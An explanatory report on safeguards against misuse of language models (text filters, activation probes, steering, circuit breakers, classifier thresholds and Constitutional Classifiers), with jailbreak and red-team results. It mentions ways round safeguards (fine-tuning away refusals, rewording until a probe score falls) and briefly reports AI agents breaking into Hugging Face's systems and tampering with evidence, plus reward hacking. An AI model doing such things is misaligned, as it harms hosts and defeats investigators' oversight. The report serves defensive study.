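# AI safeguards that need access to a model's internals and safeguards that work through an API

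## What a language model computes and where a safeguard can attach

Companies that offer large language models to the public use safeguards to try to stop users from getting help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some safeguards work only on the text a user sends or the model returns, so anyone who handles that text can run them. Others read or change numbers inside the model and require access to those numbers. This difference largely determines who can deploy a safeguard and what it costs. It also matters a great deal once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

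The main subject here is misuse by users. Developers also guard against the danger that a model may take unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, distinguishes this from the danger that malicious people may use a model to attack others. The discussion below covers unauthorised actions by models only where evidence about them bears on misuse.

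### From prompt to response

Users reach a hosted model only through a service that its developer or another company runs. A person might type "Why does bread rise?" into a chat window, or a customer's program might send the same words through an API, an interface that carries text to and from a model on someone else's computers.

The service first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. In "The bread began to rise", for example, the vector for "rise" comes to carry information about bread.

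A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and a vector of 8,000 numbers at each layer computes 480,000 activations per token, or 240 million for a 500-token prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes the text, and API users never see them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The service picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. *The LLM Engine*, a lesson from Binghamton University, describes generation as this prediction step repeated until the response is complete. The service turns the chosen tokens back into text and often streams it to the user as it is generated. A safeguard on the response therefore has to check an unfinished answer or hold the answer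 back until it is complete.

The model's weights, which are learned numbers, determine what each layer does to the vectors. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* compares them to the dials on a very large machine. There can be hundreds of billions of them, and they start at random values that training adjusts bit by bit on example text. Unlike the activations, the weights stay the same from one request to the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

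A model does most of its learning in pre-training, when the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting the same weights. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, to specialise it in a field such as radiology, or to teach it to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to undo what the developer taught.

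### Four places to attach a safeguard

A service can intervene as early as the prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sorts defences by where they attach, gives the example of WildGuard, a separate classifier that screens prompts and blocks harmful ones.

A safeguard can also attach at the other end, to the response. Llama Guard, another separate classifier, reads the response together with the prompt that led to it, which helps because some responses look harmless without the prompt. Both tools are text filters, which are classifiers that read prompts, responses or both, but nothing inside the model.

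The activations lie between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor them while the model is writing. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check examines the content. The service then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. Patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains new classifiers for each one. A small classifier of this kind is called a probe, and it adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. A probe can also detect misuse before the model starts answering, because the model computes activations for the prompt first. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that most of a probe's detections on recorded attacks came before the answer began. Safeguards can also change activations,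 as in steering.

The weights are the only one of the four places that the developer changes before any request arrives. The standard example is refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples where the model should decline. The resulting safeguard needs no extra classifier and is present wherever the model runs, until someone removes it with further training.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* uses finer categories, separating defences that rewrite a prompt from those that revise a response, but these still attach at the prompt or the response. Hosts also look for patterns across many conversations and ban accounts, which no check on a single request can replace. A customer with only an API can work on the prompt and the response, but working on the activations or weights requires running or holding the model.

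### Why developers add to refusal training

A well-trained model reliably declines harmful requests that its training anticipated. OpenAI scores GPT-6 Astra's own responses at 0.998 out of 1 for safety on its test prompts for the most severe biology risks. Models are less reliable against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that work and train the model to decline those too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers can still succeed by finding new ones. One crowd-sourced project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026)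 consider current training methods too fragile to rely on for rejecting harmful queries, so they built monitors that run while Google's models are in use.

Training has improved since then. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Part of such a gap can come from the test, because OpenAI created its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models, which would be expected to score low. GPT-6 Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent person.

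A new version of a model can also fail to refuse requests that earlier versions refused. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it on requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier models tested the same way had. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The added safeguards made up for a fault in the model that OpenAI had apparently not noticed. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused every request without the classifiers.

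A further safeguard is useful to the extent that it catches attacks the model lets through. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports encouraging results. An external red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got the model to carry out 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With a probe added, 16 of the 88 still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged.

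*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that every monitor tested flagged harmful requests more often when the model refused them than when it answered them. The ratio was 1.1 for one text filter and 1.4 for WildGuard. A filter's score on harmful requests in general will therefore overstate what it adds to a model that already refuses many of them. OpenAI tries to limit this overlap in biology by training its classifiers separately from the model's refusals, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

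Another reason to use separate classifiers is that they make safeguards quicker to repair. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Within weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

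### Recall, false alarms and rare requests

Judging a classifier takes two numbers, its recall and its false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, and the rest is its miss rate. The false-alarm rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. For example, if a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, its recall is 90%, its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 1%.

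Most classifiers produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

In the example, 90 of the 100 flags are correct, which sounds excellent. But one request in eleven was harmful, and real traffic looks nothing like that. Here is the same classifier on 100,000 requests, with harmful ones growing rarer:

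| Harmful requests in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but the number of harmless requests per harmful one changes. When that number is very large, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests produces many false alarms for each harmful request. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision, the share of flags that are correct, is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, most flags are correct only if *f* is smaller than about *rp*, which is at most the share of harmful requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case. With one attack per 1,000 interactions, a recall of 90% and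 a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 47.4% of flags are correct.

The lower rows are the realistic ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new responses to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. Based on these responses, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would break its policy on sexual content. These figures only roughly indicate how often users make such requests, because they count the model's outputs. Requests for serious help with weapons are presumably rarer still.

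The effect also occurs with real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, attacks that take over a model while it is carrying out a task. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case 88% of the time, which seems respectable. But when it was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks had made up 0.1% of cases, only about one alert in 250 would have been correct.

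A classifier's false-alarm rate also depends on the data it is run on. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe set to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data flagged only 0.56% of sessions in a collection of real coding work. So a deployer has to measure false alarms on its own traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from harmless traffic alone, at a flag rate the available reviewers can handle.

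A classifier whose flags are mostly wrong may still be worth running. In the third row of the table, it narrows 100,000 requests to 1,089, which include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. A person or a classifier that uses more compute can then check those 1,089. Blocking them all would also block 999 harmless requests, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed request could do and what happens to the people whose requests are blocked.

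Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries were passed to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). After that, most everyday health questions reached Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

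## Which safeguards each party is able to deploy

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifiers because it developed the model and runs the service. Most organisations that use a language model did not develop it, and many reach it only through someone else's API. Their level of access limits which safeguards they can deploy. Some safeguards need more access to build than to run.

### Building a safeguard and running it

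A text filter needs only text, both when its developer trains it on labelled prompts and responses and when someone runs it on new ones. A company can therefore use a ready-made filter such as Llama Guard and keep it after switching to another model.

A probe needs the model's activations both in training and in use. To train one, a developer runs labelled text through the model, records the activations at one or more layers and trains a small classifier on them. The text can come from any source. Reflection AI trained the cyber-misuse probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* partly on conversations written by other models, but it ran all of them through its own model, Beam, because the probe had to learn the patterns in Beam's activations.

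One party can build a probe and another can run it. Reflection AI's probe has only about 350,000 learned numbers, so it would be easy to copy. Collecting the roughly one million labelled passages used to train it was much harder. A developer could therefore publish probes alongside an open-weight model, for hosts that have no misuse data of their own. Those hosts would still have to test the probes on their own service. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on software for running probes, warns that a probe can get worse when the model version, prompt template or subject matter changes.

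Steering also needs activations at both stages, and to run it, the host has to change them while the model generates its answer. Software that supports probes may not support this. Khatri's library, for example, can read activations and end a response, but it cannot alter activations.

Only a party with access to a model's weights can install a circuit breaker. The training compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless text and adjusts the weights until the model's processing of harmful text breaks down. The trained model runs on the same software as before, and the circuit breaker still works when customers use the model through an API. The same is true of refusal training. API customers benefit from both safeguards without doing anything, but they cannot inspect the model to check which ones the developer used.

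### Seven parties and four safeguards

The table shows what each party can normally add for itself.

| Party | Text filter | Probe | Steering | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company hosting another developer's closed model | Yes | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it | No, but keeps the developer's |
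| Company hosting an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API customer | Yes, on its own traffic | No | No | No, but keeps the developer's |
| Customer with fine-tuning access | Yes, on its own traffic | No | No | Not through ordinary fine-tuning |
| Outside auditor | On text it receives | If given access | If given access | Can test one, but rarely install one |
| Person running downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can also remove one |

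A cloud company that hosts a closed model owns the computers that hold the model's activations. Whether its staff may read them depends on its agreement with the developer. Without permission, the company has the same options as its customers, but it can also filter all of their traffic and look for patterns across accounts.

The host of an open-weight model needs no permission beyond the model's licence. Baseten, a company that runs models for others, offered Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 through its API on the day of the model's release. According to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, Moonshot shared the weights with it in advance. A host in this position can deploy all four safeguards if it has the engineers and the training data.

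Customers who use Kimi K3 through Baseten have no more access to the model's internals than customers of a closed model. The public weights help them only if they run the model themselves or persuade Baseten to run a probe for them. Running such a model is expensive. The AI company Goodfire needed eight graphics processors (GPUs) to run one copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is less than half the size of Kimi K3.

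An API customer can still use activations by running a second, smaller model on the same text and probing that model. Goodfire built such a system with Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, to detect personal information in text. Probes on the second model scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same model read the text and answered in words. Goodfire also reports that the probes cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as common set-ups that use a language model as a judge, with comparable accuracy.

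This result shows that a small model's activations can contain information that its written verdict does not reflect. But detecting personal information is a different task from detecting misuse, and the second model's activations do not show what the hosted model is computing. For the hosted model, the whole system is a text filter, so it will miss anything that only the hosted model's activations would reveal.

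Fine-tuning access gives a customer only limited additional options for safeguards. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains and hosts a copy of the model based on them. This can teach the model to decline requests that are out of place in the customer's product. An ordinary fine-tuning service can't be used to install a circuit breaker, because it accepts only examples of text and a circuit breaker requires a training goal that depends on activations. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that the developer taught, whether or not the customer intends this. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the provider has to check that its probes still work on the customer's copy.

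Auditors do not protect live traffic, but their access limits what they can verify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the case, reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not run a new probe on it. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

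That investigation was about unauthorised actions by models, but auditors of misuse safeguards face a similar limit. They can send harmful requests through an API and measure how many succeed, but they often cannot tell whether the model's own refusal, a text filter or a probe stopped the others. Auditors can separate these only if the provider switches safeguards off for the test, as OpenAI did with its biology classifiers for SecureBio.

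A person who runs downloaded weights has as much technical access to the model as its developer. A hospital could use that access to add probes to a model on its own computers. Someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the probes out and try to train away a circuit breaker.

### Whether providers sell access to activations

No leading developer appears to sell activations or probe scores for its closed models. In summer 2026 Mitiga, a company that sells security monitoring, asked AI developers to give customers a feed of one kind of internal signal. Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reports that no such feed existed ten weeks later. Mitiga could build products on such a feed, which gives it a reason to complain that there isn't one, but also a reason to announce one if it appeared.

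Customers have been able to access the internals of some open-weight models. Goodfire launched a service called Ember in December 2024. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents it as infrastructure for aligning advanced models. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, describes it as a hosted API for controlling a model's internal features, which are patterns in its activations that often match recognisable concepts. Goodfire had trained these features on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Researchers can also use a service called NDIF to run experiments on the internals of models hosted elsewhere.

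Raw activations would be awkward to sell, even for a willing provider, because they take up so much space. Goodfire recorded activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, and they took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a 500-token prompt would produce 5.5 megabytes of activations, compared with about 2 kilobytes of text. Sharing the activations might also help a competitor copy the model.

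A probe score is a single number, small enough to return easily through an API. Khatri's library already includes an example server that returns probe verdicts with the model's answer in OpenAI's API format. But a customer who sees the scores can reword a harmful request until its score falls. A provider could reduce this risk by offering scores only to businesses it has vetted, for monitoring their own users. For now, a customer who wants a probe on a leading closed model depends on the developer to build it, run it and act on its results.

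### Probes from a company that did not develop the model

An outside company can build monitors for a model whose weights are public, as Goodfire did for Kimi K3. In October 2026 it published *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, by Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Connor Watts and colleagues. The monitors are probes for cyber misuse, built into the software that runs the model. Goodfire has not released that integration openly, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, so another host cannot simply install it. Goodfire also sells this kind of work. According to its *Customer Stories*, the things it makes with customers include monitors that run while a model is in use.

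A month earlier, the company had built probes for a different purpose on Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. These probes detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score on a task by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes caught cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning. This result concerns a model's own conduct and is little evidence of how well probes catch malicious users, but it shows that an outside company can build working probes for several large models from different developers.

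Goodfire's earlier work on Kimi K2 Thinking gives an idea of the engineering involved. The company modified SGLang, a widely used program that runs a model for many users at once. Eight GPUs shared each layer's calculations, so Goodfire copied the activations just after the GPUs had combined their results. Recording from each GPU separately would have produced fragments or duplicates. The company moved the copies to ordinary memory in the background so that the transfer did not delay the model.

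With this set-up, one group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten groups could record the 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler method on the same hardware, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The company then used the same changes to steer the model as it reasoned.

These speeds are for collecting training data, with the model reading existing text. Reading is much faster than writing new text, and Goodfire left out an optimisation that mainly speeds up writing. A well-equipped host can probably gather the data for a probe overnight, but these speeds don't show how much compute it would take to monitor live traffic.

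### Connecting a probe to live traffic

Khatri's Undercurrent, an open-source library released in November 2026, lets a host run a trained probe on live requests. The library does not include any trained probes, so the host must supply one. The host also writes a short configuration file that specifies which layers and tokens to read, which probe receives the activations and whether the probe may stop a response.

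The main difficulty is tracking which activations belong to which user. A serving engine processes many users' requests together to use its hardware efficiently. In one step, a layer might receive a table in which the first 300 rows are part of one user's long prompt and the next two rows are the latest tokens of two other users' answers. The arrangement changes from step to step, so Undercurrent reads the engine's schedule each time to match each row to a request and a position in its text. A matching error could block one user because of what another wrote.

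Khatri tested the whole process on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a probe trained to recognise toxic comments. The probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025, and the model answered. It scored an insult at 0.991, and the library stopped the response after one of a possible 20 tokens. Khatri presents this as a demonstration of the software and stresses that the probe is not a serious toxicity detector.

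The library is not yet ready for the largest models. Its connection to vLLM, another widely used serving engine, is experimental, works with only one minor version of vLLM and has been validated only with one worker process, but a model the size of Kimi K3 has to be spread over many GPUs. Anyone hosting such a model would need to extend the library or do their own engineering, as Goodfire did. Reflection AI has published instructions for connecting its probe to both SGLang and vLLM.

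### Stopping a response or only watching it

A host can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe pauses generation until it returns a result. An asynchronous probe runs on a copy of the activations while generation continues, so it adds no delay, but the user may have read the harmful text by the time the probe flags it.

Khatri gives a formula for the time that inline checks add to each step of generation:

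Δ ≈ Σ *m* (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The sum runs over all inline checks. For each check, *m* is the number of vectors it reads per step, *t*₁ is the time to copy one vector out of the model and *t*₂ is the time for the probe to score it. The formula does not include the model's size. In Khatri's tests, eight small neural-network probes took about 0.16 milliseconds each, adding 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%.

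Khatri's percentage would be higher on a real service, because the test ran GPT-2 on a laptop without a GPU, where each step is slow. If a step took 10 milliseconds and the probes were no faster, the same checks would add 13% to the time per step. Reflection AI's measurement is a better guide for large models. Its probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users when the probe had its own GPU.

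Even an inline check may not stop a response instantly. vLLM finishes the current step for all users before it ends any one request, so at least one more token comes out after the probe flags the response. One extra token rarely matters in a chat. A host that cannot accept it can hold back each token until the probe has scored it, as Reflection AI did in its tests.

Asynchronous checks can fall behind the model. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per vector, about twice as long as the model took per token. With the library set to discard vectors the probe could not process in time, responses were as fast as without a probe, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 vectors. With the library set to keep every vector, the probe processed them all, but generation slowed by 53%. A host that uses asynchronous checks has to monitor how much they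 skip, because a probe that misses half the tokens may have much lower recall than it had in testing.

The choice between inline and asynchronous checks depends on what the host can still do after an alarm. If it wants to find and ban accounts that repeatedly ask for help with fraud, an alarm a few seconds late is good enough. If the model is an agent that can run commands on a computer, the alarm has to come before the command runs. If a chat answer would be dangerous as soon as someone read it, the alarm has to come before the user sees it. A host can also run both, with one fast inline probe to stop the worst cases and slower asynchronous checks to collect evidence.

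### What happens when a check fails to answer

Inline checks can crash or take too long, so the host needs to set a time limit and decide what happens to the response when a check fails. A check that fails open lets the response continue, and one that fails closed ends it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a response cut short. In one of the paper's example configurations, the response ends if a toxicity probe takes longer than 250 milliseconds.

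Suppose that 1 in 1,000 checks times out at random and that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, failing closed would interrupt about 100, almost all of them harmless. Failing open would let those 100 through unchecked, and on average only 0.01 of them would be harmful. With these numbers, failing open looks clearly better.

But timeouts are often not random. They may be concentrated among long, complicated requests, or happen all at once when the service is overloaded, in which case a check that fails open gives no protection until the load drops. A malicious user might also learn which requests tend to time out. These are strong reasons to fail closed on the most dangerous subjects, or to pass the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with blocked biology queries.

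Time limits can also affect other users, because on vLLM waiting for one slow probe holds up every request in the same batch. Khatri therefore advises against this kind of timed wait on a busy service. The service can instead let the model keep writing and withhold the text from the user until the verdict arrives. The wait then delays only the user whose request is under review, but it wastes some computation if the service blocks the answer.

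## Building filters that read only prompts and responses

A customer who cannot get a probe can still build a text filter. The builder writes a policy on what to block and what to allow, gathers labelled examples, trains or prompts a classifier, sets its threshold and decides what happens when it flags something. Anthropic documented all of these steps in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), which describes two filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient successor, but the earlier system is still a useful example of how to build a filter.

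### Writing the policy and generating examples

That system's policy is a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless kinds include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

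A classifier trained without a harmless list can easily learn to flag chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues found the list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Making it much longer was one of the main changes they later made to reduce false alarms.

Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so Anthropic used a language model to write examples. This model had no safety training and would answer almost anything. It wrote prompts for each category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removed cases where the first had refused.

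The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate new attacks. Additional harmless text came from outside contractors, not from conversations with Claude's users. The classifiers generally improved with more training data and more kinds of variation.

This approach makes the filter quick to update. The builder can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating examples, without waiting for real cases to accumulate. But the examples include only cases the builder anticipated or the model generated, so the builder still has to test the filter against real attackers and on ordinary traffic.

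### Reading the prompt, the response or both

A filter on prompts can block a request before the model uses any computation on an answer, but it must predict what the answer would contain, while a filter on responses can check what the model wrote. Sharma and colleagues used one filter of each kind and made both by fine-tuning Claude.

Their output classifier saw only the response, so it could miss harmful content that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. They therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to obscure the answer in this way. Llama Guard and the "exchange classifiers" in Anthropic's later system avoid the problem by reading the prompt and response together.

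On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, 14% of attacks succeeded when Claude had only its safety training. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

A filter that checks only the finished response has the full context but keeps the user waiting. Anthropic's output classifier instead checks the response as it streams. It produces a new score after every token, and the service stops the stream when a score passes the threshold.

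To train it, the researchers gave each example response a single label, *y*, for the whole text. The classifier had to predict that label from every opening stretch of the response, however short. Training minimised this quantity:

*L* = *λL*ₜₑₓₜ + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ)

*p*ₖ is the classifier's estimate, after *k* tokens, of the probability that the full response is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Because the penalty is summed over every token, the classifier gets a lower total if it recognises a harmful response early. The other term rewards the classifier for continuing to predict ordinary text, and *λ* sets that term's weight.

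During training, *p*ₖ gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the classifier is used, because the service stops a response as soon as one score passes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the service stops the response at the second token, regardless of the third score.

The software around the classifier also has to work. During red-teaming, a mistake in the service allowed it to send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, so one participant seemed to have broken the system completely.

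### Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

A system with two classifiers has two thresholds, and the builder has to choose them together. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. The limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts.

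When a filter flags an exchange, the system can stop the response, send the request to a weaker model, alert a reviewer or just record the flag on the account, and the choice can depend on the type of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. Some are fine-tuned, while others are ordinary Claude models prompted to detect it.

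The service should record every flag, whatever else the flag triggers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could run this search because it still had the text. A text filter can search stored conversations for something new at any time, but a probe would need the model to process them again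 unless someone had saved the activations.

### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They argue that a non-expert attempting a complex process would need many reliable answers, so getting one by luck would be of limited use.

About 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten weapons-related questions. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

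None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. So the classifiers let some harmful information through, although the grading may overstate how much, because long answers scored well even when they were not very useful.

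Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much partial protection helps. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry or look up missing steps elsewhere, and the researchers stress that this is an illustration, not a forecast.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The red-teaming showed that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but building one that does so while letting ordinary users work is much harder.

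The researchers next built a practical version. They used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers, adjusted the thresholds and wrote a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested this version on automated jailbreak attempts, including techniques missing from the training data. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. The researchers had discarded attempts that failed even on a model with no safety training, so 86% is not a typical success rate for jailbreaks. No human red team attacked this version in the study.

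The new classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an estimate based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. With the broader constitution from the red-teaming, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%, which suggests that covering more subjects leads to more wrongful refusals.

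The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A developer might accept that increase for the most dangerous subjects, but adding a separate pair of classifiers for every kind of misuse would quickly become expensive.

### Prompting a general model or training a classifier

The quickest way to build a filter is to give a general-purpose language model the policy and ask whether a text breaks it. This needs no training data, and the builder can change the policy by editing the prompt. A trained classifier takes more work to build but can be smaller and cheaper to run.

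Anthropic compared its trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as the filter. It tried three prompting methods, one of which included 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less than any of the prompted filters, even though they were built on a smaller model.

A test of commercial filters seems to contradict this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation CeSIA. In early 2025, CeSIA's researchers tested whether products such as Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Prompt Guard could recognise harmful prompts. The dataset had 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts in 11 subject areas, plus more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. For comparison, the researchers asked general models, including versions of GPT-4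 and Claude 3.5, to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

The general models did much better. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in some of the most dangerous areas, such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Some products flagged anything written in the style of a known jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, apparently because they had learned to detect that style rather than harmful requests. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

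The comparison put some of the products at a disadvantage. Prompt Guard, for example, is designed to detect jailbreaks, not plainly worded harmful requests. CeSIA replies that a company buying a filter needs protection against both.

The BELLS score is also a rough guide. It gives a quarter of the weight to recall on plain harmful prompts, a quarter to recall on jailbreaks and half to avoiding false alarms, so a filter that flagged everything or nothing would score 50%. The test has only 330 harmless prompts, too few to reliably distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, a difference of 200 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless requests.

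These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because its classifiers were capable general models with additional training and could draw on a broad understanding of language. The best specialised product on BELLS, NVIDIA's NeMo, also relied on a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence favours starting with a model that understands the text and training it further if there is enough data. All the products and models in the comparison are now old, so a buyer should repeat the test with current ones.

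Training can also make a general model worse at following a new policy. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. On the related task of spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, this gave 75% of the improvement from training on that task directly. But the models also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation when told to look only for cyberattacks. One of them, when shown a harmful cyber request and asked whether the user was French, tended to say yes.

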